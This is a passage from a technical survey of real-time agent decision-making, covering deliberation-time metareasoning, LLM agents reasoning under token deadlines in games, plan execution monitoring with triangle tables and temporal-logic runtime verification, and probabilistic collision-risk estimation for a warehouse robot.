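De Nijs and Stuckey make these policies safe by checking them before the agents act. The program draws one policy for each agent and rejects the combination if it would exceed the current limit. In the ten-house example, ten draws in a row would fail about once in 17,000 attempts. If no draw succeeds, the program can give each agent the policy that uses the least at that moment. This combination must be within the limit, because the lowest possible use can't exceed the average.

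De Nijs and Stuckey point out that re-planning after every step would be a form of MPC, but it takes time and requires the agents to communicate. Their method therefore re-plans only when the next actions would exceed the limit, or when expected future use has moved at least α standard deviations from the estimate made at the last planning step. Each new plan starts from the previous prices, which saves computation.

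Re-planning more often isn't always better. In a simulation of houses with electric heating, the agents did best when they re-planned only if their next actions would exceed the power limit. Each new plan discards combinations with high power use, so frequent re-planning leaves some of the available power unused. In another simulation, rovers had a 5% chance of breaking down on each move with the resource and a 20% chance without it. Frequent re-planning helped in this case, perhaps because it moved resources from broken rovers to working ones.

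In small versions of the heating problem, conditional re-planning came very close to the best possible reward in a fraction of the time exact methods needed. In larger tests, policies that controlled only average use regularly exceeded the limit. Conditional re-planning never did, and it took much less time than re-planning at every step. However, de Nijs and Stuckey measured total computing time, not the longest time needed for a single decision, so a system with a fixed decision cycle would still need a default action.

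Their guarantee also assumes that the agents can always choose actions within the limit. They note that a modeller can ensure this by adding an action that uses none of the resource and has an infinitely bad reward. But the real system must also have an action that uses none of the resource. A heater can switch off for a cycle, for example, but a drone has no such option in flight because it needs power to stay in the air.

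## Choosing how long to deliberate

With a fixed allowance of 90 ms per cycle, the warehouse robot has as much time to choose between two empty aisles as to cross a busy one. An agent could instead make easy decisions immediately and spend several cycles on hard ones. It would then have to estimate how much further planning would help, and its surroundings keep changing while it makes that estimate.

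### The value of computation

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed the value of computation as a measure for choosing how long to deliberate. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation.

Suppose the robot can take a route on the left, which needs 40 cycles, or one on the right, which needs either 32 or 52 with equal probability. A search lasting 3 cycles would find out which. Without the search, the robot should go left, because the right-hand route takes 42 cycles on average. With the search, it takes the right-hand route half the time, and the average falls to

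0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 40 = 36 cycles.

The search saves 4 cycles and takes 3, so its value is 1. If it took 5 cycles, its value would be −1 and the robot should leave at once.

A computation is worth its time only if it might change the action. If the right-hand route needed either 41 or 43 cycles, the robot would go left whatever the search found, so searching would waste time.

An agent that judges computations one at a time can stop too early. Suppose the right-hand route takes 52 cycles on average and has two uncertain stretches, each of which may turn out to be 10 cycles shorter or longer. Checking a stretch takes half a cycle. One check changes the route's expected length to 42 or 62 cycles. The robot still goes left in either case, so the check has a value of −0.5. But a quarter of the time, checking both stretches reveals a 32-cycle route, which is 8 cycles shorter than the left-hand route.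 The two checks therefore save 8 × 0.25 = 2 cycles on average and take one cycle.

For an anytime algorithm, the performance profile supplies the expected gains. Here is an invented profile for the robot's route planner:

| Cycles spent planning | Expected length of the route | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 2 | 45 | 47 |
| 3 | 43 | 46 |
| 4 | 42.5 | 46.5 |

The robot should stop planning after 3 cycles, because the fourth would take a full cycle and shorten the route by only half a cycle. This rule works when each cycle of planning gains less than the one before. If a planner would find nothing for two cycles and then a large improvement, the rule would stop it before it found the improvement.

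The table also assumes that every cycle of delay is equally harmful. That is reasonable for a robot parked at the edge of the aisle, but for one stalled in the middle, another cycle of planning could lead to a collision.

### The regress and bounded optimality

Estimating the value of a search also takes time. The robot could first work out whether that estimate is worth making, but this calculation takes time too, and so on without end. Muppidi and colleagues warn that an agent that plans how long to plan can end up paralysed.

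Russell and Subramanian use the term "metalevel rationality" for the ideal of finding the best combination of computations and action for every decision. I. J. Good described a similar ideal in 1971, using chess programs as an example. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. For example, a chess program would have to determine which positions are worth examining before examining them.

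Their reply is to optimise the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment:

l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E),

where L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected value of what the agent does when M runs program l in environment E. The time a program spends deciding how long to plan is already part of V, so there is no further level to consider.

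To see what difference this makes, suppose 30% of the robot's decisions are hard. A search takes 3 cycles and saves 8 on a hard decision but nothing on an easy one. The robot's computer can run four programs:

| Program | Average cycles lost per decision |
|---|---|
| Never search | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 |
| Always search | 3.0 |
| Identify hard decisions perfectly, which takes 2 cycles, and search only for those | 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.9 |
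| Apply a rough test that takes 0.1 cycles and is right 90% of the time | 0.1 + 0.34 × 3 + 0.03 × 8 = 1.36 |

The rough test is the best program, although it sometimes searches unnecessarily and sometimes misses a hard decision. The perfect test makes neither mistake but does worse than never searching. The ranking also depends on the environment. If 90% of decisions were hard, always searching would still lose 3 cycles per decision, but the rough test would lose 3.28.

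The designer now has the hard work of finding the best program before the robot starts. Russell and Subramanian do this for a simple class of machines, including their mail sorter. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if speeding up its machine by some constant factor lets it do at least as well as any program on the original machine, once the problems are complex enough. The doubling schedule from "Search and re-planning that return an answer by the deadline" can be used to build programs that meet this standard whatever the deadline.

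### Deadlines that expire during the search

In situated temporal planning, the clock starts when the planner does, so a plan can expire while the planner is still working on it. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, give the example of an agent that must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. It has two partial plans:

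| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | In 6 minutes | At any time |
| Known part of the journey | 22 minutes | 2 minutes to call, 20 to ride |
| Unknown part | A 10-minute bus ride with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing | Payment takes 1 or 10 minutes, with equal probability |
| Planning still needed | 8 minutes | 4 or 8 minutes, with equal probability |

Suppose the agent must complete a plan before it moves. It cannot finish the train plan before the train leaves. The taxi gets there in time only if payment is quick and the agent calls it by minute 7, which is possible only if planning takes 4 minutes. Quick payment and 4-minute planning each have probability 0.5, so the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent divides its planning time equally between the two plans, it is certain to fail.

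An agent that can act on an unfinished plan does much better. It works on the taxi plan for 4 minutes and calls the taxi if it has found a plan that arrives in time, which happens with probability 0.25. Otherwise it boards the train and plans the rest of the journey on the way. The probability of success is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

Boarding the train without considering the taxi would succeed 80% of the time, so most of the improvement comes from being able to leave before the plan is complete. If the agent had only 25 minutes, it could never finish a plan in time to follow it, but it would still have a 50% chance of success if it called the taxi immediately.

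In the general model, each partial plan i has a probability mᵢ(t′) that completing it takes exactly t′ units of computing time, and a probability Dᵢ(u) that its deadline has passed by time u. If the planner works on plan i for t units, starting at time b, the probability that it finds a usable plan is

sᵢ = Σ mᵢ(t′) · (1 − Dᵢ(b + t′)),

where the sum runs over t′ from 0 to t. For the taxi, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 for the 4-minute case and 0.5 × 0 for the 8-minute case, or 0.25 in total. If the partial plans are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − Π(1 − sᵢ).

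Finding the schedule with the highest probability of success is NP-hard. It is easier when the planner knows every deadline, because in one of the best schedules the planner then works on one plan at a time, starting with the earliest deadline. Practical planners use a rougher rule, dividing planning time into small slices and giving the next slice to a plan whose chance of success is high for the time it needs and would drop a lot if it waited. If two plans each need 5 minutes of work and only 6 minutes are left, the planner should concentrate on one.

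### Acting on an unfinished plan

The airport agent knows its probabilities exactly, but a real planner must estimate them from the search itself, and early estimates can be badly wrong. Coles and colleagues point out that such an error wastes only a little of an ordinary situated planner's search effort. If the planner has already sent an action for execution, the same error can make the goal unreachable.

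They therefore also estimate the value of the information that further search would provide. In principle, the agent should act only if no further step of search is worth more than acting now. Working this out exactly means solving a POMDP, which can take exponential time. Coles and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for the case where the agent considers one search step and one action, but it is too slow to run inside a planner. Their working system uses an approximation:

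1. The planner estimates the probability of success if it executes each possible next action now, and the probability if it keeps searching for a while.
2. It considers an action ready only if it has already explored at least 10 states that follow from it.
3. It executes the best of these actions if its probability of success is higher than that of waiting by more than a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.025, 0.1 and 0.25.
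4. If a less-explored action looks better than waiting by more than half the threshold, the planner searches only the plans that begin with that action.

Once the planner executes an action, it has to discard every partial plan that begins differently.

Coles and colleagues tested the system on problems from the RoboCup Logistics League, in which one, two or three robots work in a simulated factory. They measured time by the number of states the planner expanded and varied how many it could expand per second to simulate slower and faster processors. On slow processors, the new planner solved more problems than one that had to complete its plan first. The difference shrank as the processor became faster. On a set of office-delivery problems, both planners solved nearly everything.

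Weakening the safeguards made the planner do worse on fast processors. When Coles and colleagues let it act after exploring just one state, it did worse than the planner that never acted early. Without step 4, it also did worse in the two-robot problems. An agent with enough time to finish its plan gains nothing by starting early and may commit itself to a poor action. Coles and colleagues hope to make the planner recognise time pressure and switch methods automatically. They suggest space robots as one use because processors in space are often at least ten times slower than those on Earth.

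Both studies assume that actions do what the model predicts, so they don't account for events such as a train running late. The only uncertainty is about planning time and the parts of the plan that the planner hasn't found yet.

### Learning when to search longer

Muppidi and colleagues train a neural network to make the rough test that bounded optimality requires. Their planner follows the design of the game program AlphaZero. One network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and Monte Carlo tree search uses it to look ahead. Without the search, the network can suggest a move in about 2 ms. This reflex policy keeps the agent acting while the search runs. A second, much smaller network, the gate, sets how long the search lasts.

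The game advances in frames, which are its decision cycles. The agent repeats these steps:

1. The gate examines the current state and chooses a number of frames k, from 1 to 4.
2. Tree search runs for k frames, with 32 simulations per frame.
3. For the first k − 1 frames, the agent plays the moves of the reflex policy.
4. In frame k, it plays the move that the search has chosen.

With k = 1, the agent runs a search of 32 simulations for every move. With k = 4, it runs a search of 128 simulations for one move in four and makes the other three without searching. The average computation per frame is the same, so the gate only controls how the agent distributes it.

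The world changes while the search runs, so the search first simulates the k − 1 reflex moves and then looks for a good move from the resulting state. Ramstedt and Pal handled a fixed one-step delay by adding the pending action to the state. Muppidi and colleagues don't need to add it, because the agent computes each reflex move from the current state.

The planner was trained first, then left unchanged while the gate learned by trial and error. The gate received only the game's own rewards, with no separate penalty for planning time. If a long search lets a ghost catch Pac-Man, the lost points are the penalty. A reward that arrives k frames later is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward after a four-frame search counts about 96% as much as an immediate one. Without this adjustment for search length, the gate would learn as if a four-frame search took only one frame.

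The tests used real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, and two board games with clocks, Speed Hex and Speed Go. In the board games, the position stays fixed during a search, but the search uses up the player's clock. The gate chose among four search sizes, from 2 to 128 simulations in Hex and from 16 to 96 in Go. A player whose clock ran out had to continue with the reflex policy. When Muppidi and colleagues instead made running out of time an immediate loss in Hex, the gate could win largely by saving clock time, so they considered that version too easy.

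| Game | Best fixed search length | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, points | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris, points | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake, points | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex, expected score from 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go, expected score from 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate also did better than choosing the search length at random, and in the board games it beat two hand-written rules. One rule always ran the largest search, and the other spent most of the time in the middle of the game. The better of the two scored 0.46 in Hex and 0.50 in Go.

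In Pac-Man, the gate chose short searches when a ghost was close and long ones when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it reacted at once on a nearly empty board and often searched for four frames on a crowded one. A nearby ghost can catch Pac-Man during the search, while a careless placement in Tetris does more harm on a crowded board. A fixed rule such as "search longer when in danger" would have failed in one of the two games.

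Adding computation may still help more than dividing it better. In a separate comparison used to choose the planner, one version scored 3,235 in Pac-Man with 128 simulations per frame. This is well above the gate's score, but it took four times as much computation per frame.

### A test on two processors

In training, the simulator counted 32 simulations as one frame. To test the gate against a real clock, Muppidi and colleagues ran the game on one graphics processor and the search on another. They tested three types of processor and five frame rates from 8 to 12 frames per second, without retraining the gate. At 9 frames per second, a four-frame search has 444 ms to finish. On the fastest processor, the H100, searches took 122 ms on average, and 95% finished within 205 ms. At this frame rate, the scores in all three games stayed close to those in simulation.

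The results at 12 frames per second varied more:

| Game | H100 | A100 | A40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, missed deadlines | 0.014% | 0.188% | 50.7% |
| Pac-Man, missed deadlines | 3.9% | 30.4% | 13.1% |

In Snake, no processor missed more than 0.005% of deadlines at any speed. In Tetris, the A40's miss rate jumped because the slowest 5% of searches no longer fit even into four frames. At 8 frames per second, the A40 had missed only 0.046% of its deadlines.

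The 30% miss rate in Pac-Man is harder to explain. Muppidi and colleagues blame a small number of very slow searches, but they also report that at least 95% of searches met the four-frame deadline, and the slowest 5% cannot account for a 30% miss rate. Many of the misses may have occurred at the shorter deadlines, for k from 1 to 3. Scores fell less than one might expect from the miss rates, presumably because the reflex policy keeps playing until a late result arrives.

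The method needs a simulator that correctly predicts what happens during the search. A warehouse robot would have to predict the movements of people and vehicles several cycles ahead. The reflex policy is a better default than standing still or repeating the last move, because it responds to the current state. But nobody has verified that its moves are safe, and the agent uses it in three of every four frames when it searches longest.

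### Language models with two threads

A language model can spend thousands of tokens on one decision. In Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games built by Wen and colleagues, the agent that planned across several cycles lost almost all of its score as the cycles shortened. AgileThinker combines that agent with one that answers within every cycle, and its score fell only from 0.90 with 32,000-token cycles to 0.58 with 4,000-token cycles.

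AgileThinker runs two models at once. The planning thread uses DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of reasoning and may need several cycles to finish. The reactive thread uses the faster DeepSeek V3 and starts near the end of each cycle. It receives the latest game state and whatever the planning thread has written so far, and must choose an action before the cycle ends. In *Snake*, for example, the unfinished reasoning might already show that eating the nearest apple will trap the snake. The reactive thread can use that information even if the snake has moved since the reasoning began.

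The averages hide differences between the games:

| Game | Cycle in tokens | Planning only | Reactive only | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| *Freeway* | 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| *Snake* | 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| *Snake* | 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| *Overcooked* | 32,000 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| *Overcooked* | 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

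Planning alone did slightly better than AgileThinker in *Freeway* and clearly better in *Snake* with the longest cycle, and the reactive model alone did better in *Snake* with the shortest. AgileThinker's main advantage is that it never did very badly. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with the newer DeepSeek V3.2 on hard versions of the games, although the reactive model was slightly ahead in *Freeway* and *Overcooked* with 4,000 tokens.

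A designer still has to decide how much of each cycle to give the reactive thread. With a cycle of 8,000 tokens, the best allowance was about 5,000 in *Freeway* and 2,000 in the other two games, close to the most the reactive model normally used in each game. A smaller allowance cut off its answers, and a larger one made it start earlier, when less of the planning thread's reasoning was available.

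Wen and colleagues also let R1 write a program to choose the actions. In *Freeway* this worked well when the cycle was long, and the score reached 0.96. R1 could write an ordinary search through the possible moves for that game. In *Snake* the programs looked only a few moves ahead, and in *Overcooked* they often ignored the partner's actions. Scores in both of these games stayed at or below 0.6 at medium difficulty.

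The comparison was repeated with a real clock to check that counting tokens was realistic. AgileThinker again did best in all three games, scoring 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89. However, each cycle lasted six minutes because the model took about 0.047 seconds per token. At that speed, the warehouse robot's 100 ms cycle would allow two tokens.

### Training against the clock

AgileThinker adds a second model but does not change either model. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to stop reasoning and act. They used two games, *Frogger* and *Snake*, and combined three techniques.

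One approach is to train the model in a game that keeps advancing, so that it loses rewards by answering late. Another is to insert each new observation into the model's context while it is still reasoning. Otherwise the model sees nothing new until it acts, and may choose a move for a situation that has already changed.

The third technique is to increase the time pressure gradually, so that the model can learn to play well before it has to play fast. Training starts with cycles of 1,600 tokens and shortens them by a constant proportion, about 20%, every 40 training steps until they reach 50 tokens after 640 steps.

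Schneider and colleagues added the techniques one at a time and measured the reward in *Snake*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three columns show a variant of the game that the model had not trained on:

| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New variant, 200 | New variant, 100 | New variant, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
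| In a game that advances | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| With new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| With gradually rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in the advancing game made the largest difference. New observations helped mainly with 200-token cycles, and rising time pressure helped mainly with shorter cycles. These differences may depend on the order of the additions, because Schneider and colleagues did not test rising time pressure without new observations. On the new variant with 50-token cycles, new observations and rising time pressure together added only 0.08.

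### Why truncated reasoning failed in one study and worked in the other

A simpler way to meet a deadline is to stop the model's reasoning at a token limit and make it answer. In Wen and colleagues' tests, R1 averaged only 0.01 with a 4,000-token limit, compared with 0.39 for V3, which answers without long reasoning. R1 usually hit the limit before reaching a decision, so it typically produced no useful action. It could play well when its reasoning fit within the limit. On the easy version of *Overcooked*, it scored 0.82 with an 8,000-token limit.

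In the tests by Schneider and colleagues, truncation was the strongest alternative to their own method, and the two were about equal with 400-token cycles. Truncation probably did well because the model had trained with the limit. It was rewarded only for what it could work out before the cut, so it could learn to decide sooner. R1 had learned to reason at length and had the limit imposed only during the test. The two studies also used different models, games and limits, so training may not explain the whole difference.

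Even with training, a fixed limit has a cost. The model must act in every cycle and cannot spend two cycles on a hard decision. Schneider and colleagues show this in a *Frogger* task that the model had not trained on, where a frog has to cross a road and come back. They separate games lost through a bad move from games lost because a car hit the frog before the model had acted:

| Training | Cycle in tokens | Won | Lost by a bad move | Lost by acting too late |
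|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 400 | 49.2% | 0% | 50.8% |
| In a game that waits | 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| With truncated reasoning | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| With truncated reasoning | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| With all three techniques | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| With all three techniques | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The truncated model was never late, but with 50-token cycles it made a fatal move in three games out of four. The model trained with all three techniques sometimes took longer than a cycle and lost some games as a result, but it made far fewer bad moves and won almost three times as often.

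Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, using their model trained in the waiting game for both threads. Across all cycle lengths, it earned only 18% of the possible reward on new variants. This is a hard test for AgileThinker, since Wen and colleagues designed it around much larger models. Training a model under time pressure isn't always possible. A designer who can use a model only through its provider's interface may have to use a second thread instead, which works less well if the provider hides the model's reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Wen and colleagues could pass on only the planning thread's finished answers, and the combination scored 0.26 in *Freeway* with 4,000-token cycles.

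Both studies used small games with a handful of possible moves. Schneider and colleagues trained a single model with 4 billion parameters and measured time in tokens rather than seconds. Their third technique also requires control over the speed of the world, which is easy in a game but impossible on a real road.

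## Monitoring execution and estimating risk

An agent chooses its actions based on predictions, and some of these will be wrong however long it deliberates. The warehouse robot may find a gate closed or drop a parcel on the way. It will also notice hundreds of small differences from its predictions that don't matter. Re-planning after each one would waste most of its cycles, but if it ignores every difference, it will sooner or later follow a plan that can't work.

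A monitor has to pick out the differences that matter, and do so within the same 100 ms cycle as everything else.

### Annotating a plan with its conditions

Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute, already had a monitor of this kind. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes PLANEX1, a program that carried out the robot's plans, skipping any steps that were no longer necessary. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, then stored each plan in a "triangle table", which lists what every step needs and which earlier step provides it.

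The conditions come from working backwards from the goal. The regression of a condition through an action is whatever must be true before the action for the condition to be true afterwards. Repeating this for each step of a delivery plan gives the following table:

| Next step | What the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Drive to the shelf | Parcel on the shelf, gripper empty, both routes open |
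| Pick up the parcel | Robot at the shelf, parcel on the shelf, gripper empty, route to the bay open |
| Drive to the bay | Robot holding the parcel, route to the bay open |
| Put the parcel down | Robot holding the parcel, robot at the bay |
| None | Parcel at the bay |

The program reads the table from the bottom up. If the last row is true, the robot has finished. Otherwise, the robot takes the step in the lowest row whose conditions hold. If a worker hands it the parcel, the robot skips the first two steps. If the parcel slips back onto the shelf, the robot picks it up again. If the parcel falls in an aisle, no row is true, so the robot has to re-plan. A crate blocking some other aisle doesn't appear in the table, so the robot carries on.

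A plan of n steps needs at most n + 1 of these checks per cycle, and each only compares stored conditions with the current state. The alternative is to store nothing and simulate the rest of the plan from the current state each time. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, notes that annotation takes more memory than simulation but leaves less work during execution.

Fritz also points out that PLANEX can get stuck in a loop. If the gripper is broken, the conditions for picking up the parcel remain true after every failed attempt, so the robot keeps trying. The table shows that the step is possible according to the model, but the model doesn't account for the broken gripper.

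Another weakness is that a plan can remain possible after the reason for choosing it has gone. In an example that Fritz adapts, a woodcutter must rest whenever she is tired. Her plan is based on her tiring after three chops, so it schedules a rest then. She is tired after two, but nothing physically prevents a third chop, so a check of the plan's conditions finds no problem. Fritz and co-authors dealt with this by also storing the assumptions behind the plan. Each chop is labelled "not tired", and the agent discards the plan if the label is false when it reaches that step.

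Observing a condition can also take time. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2000), Boutilier asks when an observation is worth that time. Like the value of computation in the last section, the value of an observation depends on how likely it is to change the plan. Suppose the robot can check a distant gate in 2 cycles, and would lose 20 cycles if it reached the gate and found it closed. If the gate is closed 5% of the time, the check saves at most 1 cycle on average, which is less than the 2 it takes. If the gate is closed 15% of the time, the check can save up to 3, so it may be worth making.

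Boutilier treats the whole problem as a POMDP, because sensors make mistakes and a condition that fails now may be true again by the time the plan needs it. For example, a traffic jam on a road the driver won't reach for three hours may clear by then. Fritz objects that the method requires the probability of every possible failure, as well as the value of the best alternative plan at every point, which ordinary planners don't compute.

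### Checking that a plan is still the best

A plan may still reach the goal after a better one has become available. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) presents a way to check whether this has happened. Fritz and McIlraith developed it after working on robot football, where the robots observe the game about ten times a second and have to decide each time whether to keep their plan.

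Fritz and McIlraith's method reuses the queue left over from an A* search. When A* finds the best plan, the queue still contains many unfinished alternatives. Each has an estimated total cost that never exceeds the true cost of completing it, and no estimate is lower than the cost of the chosen plan. The plan is optimal as long as both facts remain true. The method therefore stores a formula for each of these costs instead of a number. It also keeps the alternatives that the planner rejected as impossible, since a change in the world might make them possible.

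They illustrate this with a buyer who can go to either of two markets. With invented prices, the formulas for buying r items might be:

- Market 1: 10 for driving + 4r
- Market 2: 20 for driving + 3r

For 5 items, Market 1 is cheaper, at 30 against 35. If the order rises to 8, the program recalculates both formulas, and Market 1 is still cheaper, at 42 against 44. If it rises to 12, Market 2 becomes cheaper and the buyer needs to re-plan. If a price that appears in neither formula changes, the program has nothing to recalculate.

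They tested the method on 2,574 disturbances to shopping problems of this kind. Each disturbance changed a single fact or number in the current state.

| Result of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| The plan is still optimal | 1,785 |
| The plan no longer works | 105 |
| A better plan may exist | 684 |

In 340 of the 684 cases in the last row, re-planning showed that the old plan was still the best. These false alarms occur because an unfinished alternative can look better than the old plan until the planner completes it. But if the check passes, the plan is always optimal according to the model.

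The check was on average 209 times as fast as planning from scratch, and about 140 times as fast in a second set of problems. It was slower in only 8 of the 2,574 cases. It would probably lose some of this advantage if many things changed at once, because more of the formulas would need recalculating. Fritz and McIlraith didn't compare it with planners that repair an earlier search. The check's work is at most proportional to the size of the original search tree, but that may still be far more than a robot can do in one cycle.

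*Monitoring Policy Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) extends the idea to MDPs. The program stores formulas for the rewards, costs and probabilities in the planner's search tree and recalculates the ones that an unexpected state affects. At the aisle, the expected cost of crossing is 1 + 40p cycles, where p is the probability of a stall. If the floor has dried and p has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected cost drops from 5 cycles to 3, and the robot can switch from the 4-cycle detour to crossing without a new search.

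### Compiling a requirement into an automaton

Plan annotations disappear when the agent changes its plan, but many requirements apply whatever the plan is. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) therefore specifies the desired behaviour of both the agent and its environment in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic.

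A program can turn a formula in linear temporal logic, the most common version, into a runtime monitor. Take the requirement "the robot stays out of the aisle until it has received a clear signal". Its monitor has three states:

| Current verdict | Nothing relevant happens | Clear signal arrives | Robot enters without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Undecided | True | False |
| True | True | True | True |
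| False | False | False | False |

Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, summarise the standard construction:

1. The program builds one automaton that accepts every infinite sequence of events satisfying the formula, and another that accepts every sequence violating it.
2. In each automaton, it marks the states from which an accepted continuation still exists. The first automaton now recognises histories that could still satisfy the formula, and the second recognises those that could still violate it.
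3. It makes both automata deterministic, so that each history leads to exactly one state, and runs them side by side.

The verdict is "false" when no continuation can satisfy the formula, "true" when none can violate it, and "undecided" otherwise. A "true" or "false" verdict therefore never changes.

During execution, the monitor looks up one table entry per event, however long the robot has been running. Building the monitor beforehand takes more computation, because the automata in step 1 can be exponentially larger than the formula, and step 3 can add another exponential increase. Requirements that people write by hand are often short enough that this growth doesn't matter.

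### Requirements that observation cannot settle

Suppose the robot must return to its charger infinitely often. After any finite history, it might still do so or might never return again, so the verdict is always "undecided".

Bollig defines a requirement as monitorable if every history has some continuation that leads to a verdict. This is a weaker condition than it sounds, because the monitor may be able to give only one of the two verdicts:

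| Requirement | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never collides | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot eventually delivers | Yes | No | Yes |
| The robot stays out until it has a clear signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot returns to its charger forever | No | No | No |

A monitor for the second requirement can confirm a delivery, but it can't raise an alarm unless the designer adds a time limit.

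A monitor can settle some requirements only at the beginning of a run, such as "the robot is charging at the second step, or it returns to its charger forever". If the robot is charging at the second step, the monitor outputs "true". Otherwise, it outputs "undecided" for the rest of the run, so there is no point in continuing to run the monitor. A program can detect such cases in advance, although doing so is PSPACE-hard for formulas in linear temporal logic.

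The table assumes that anything could happen next. A model of the system can rule out some continuations and allow earlier verdicts. In one of Bollig's examples, the system produces either an error or a recovery signal, but never both. When the recovery signal appears, the monitor can conclude that no error will occur, which it couldn't do without the model.

A model can also help the monitor infer a fault that no sensor detects directly. But Bollig describes a system in which every fault eventually produces a signal that reveals it to an observer, though no fixed number of cycles is always enough. Such a guarantee would be of little use to a robot stalled in the aisle, so the designer should require detection within a stated number of cycles.

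### Missing and imprecise readings

The standard construction treats anything that doesn't appear in the record of events as false. Ferrando and Malvone use a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste to show why this is a problem. One requirement is that it must not abandon its mission unless there is gamma radiation. If the rover returns to base and the record contains no radiation reading, the monitor reports a violation, even though the sensor may have failed and the rover may have been right to leave.

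Each fact is replaced with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If the record contains neither, the fact is unknown.

Numerical readings can also be missing. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that checks whether the last three readings of a processor's load total at most 15. The monitor keeps a running total by adding each new reading and subtracting the one from three steps earlier. In the example, the first reading is missing but must be between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7.

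If the monitor stores the missing value as a range, it calculates a total between 12 and 20 and can't reach a verdict. This is because it doesn't record that the value it subtracts is the same one it added at the start. If it instead stores the missing value as an unknown x, the total is x + 4 + 5 + 7 − x = 16, which is a definite violation.

The formulas could grow as more readings go missing. Kallwies and colleagues prove that if the formulas involve only true-or-false values or only linear arithmetic, the monitor can summarise them in a fixed amount of memory without losing any verdicts. When a specification combines the two, the memory needed can grow with the length of the run.

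### From a sensor reading to a collision risk

These monitors distinguish possible outcomes from certain ones. At the aisle, a collision is possible whenever the robot crosses, so the verdict "undecided" is of little use. The robot needs an estimate of how likely a collision is.

Suppose the robot has a sensor that should fire when it stalls. It fires with probability 0.8 if the robot has stalled and 0.1 if it hasn't. In 1,000 crossings, we would expect:

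| | Sensor fires | Sensor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has stalled | 80 | 20 |
| Robot is moving | 90 | 810 |
| Probability of a stall | 80/170 = 0.47 | 20/830 = 0.024 |
| Collision risk | 0.47 × 0.2 = 0.094 | 0.024 × 0.2 = 0.005 |

Because stalls are rare, more than half the alarms are false, even though the sensor is usually right. The alarm is still useful, since it raises the estimated risk from 0.02 to 0.094.

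A second sensor could make the estimate much more precise. One alarm multiplies the odds of a stall by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and two independent alarms multiply them by 64, which raises the probability of a stall to 0.88 and the collision risk to 0.18. But if the same patch of oil could trigger both sensors, the second alarm may add almost no information.

For a longer run, the monitor keeps a probability b(s) for every state s the system might be in, and updates these probabilities in each cycle. This is called filtering. After observation o, the new probabilities are

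b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s) · b(s),

where the sum runs over the previous states s. The symbol ∝ means that the program then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum predicts where the system has moved, and the factor O(o | s′) corrects the prediction using the observation.

The monitor also needs rₕ(s), the probability that the system violates the requirement within h steps of state s. This is 1 if s is already a violation. For other states, r₀(s) = 0 and

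rₕ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · rₕ₋₁(s′).

The estimated risk is the average of rₕ(s) over all states, weighted by b(s).

The horizon h can greatly affect the estimated risk. Suppose a stalled robot can't move and faces a collision risk of 0.2 in each cycle. The probability of a collision within three cycles is then 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. After one alarm, the estimated risk is 0.47 × 0.49 = 0.23, more than twice the risk for a single cycle.

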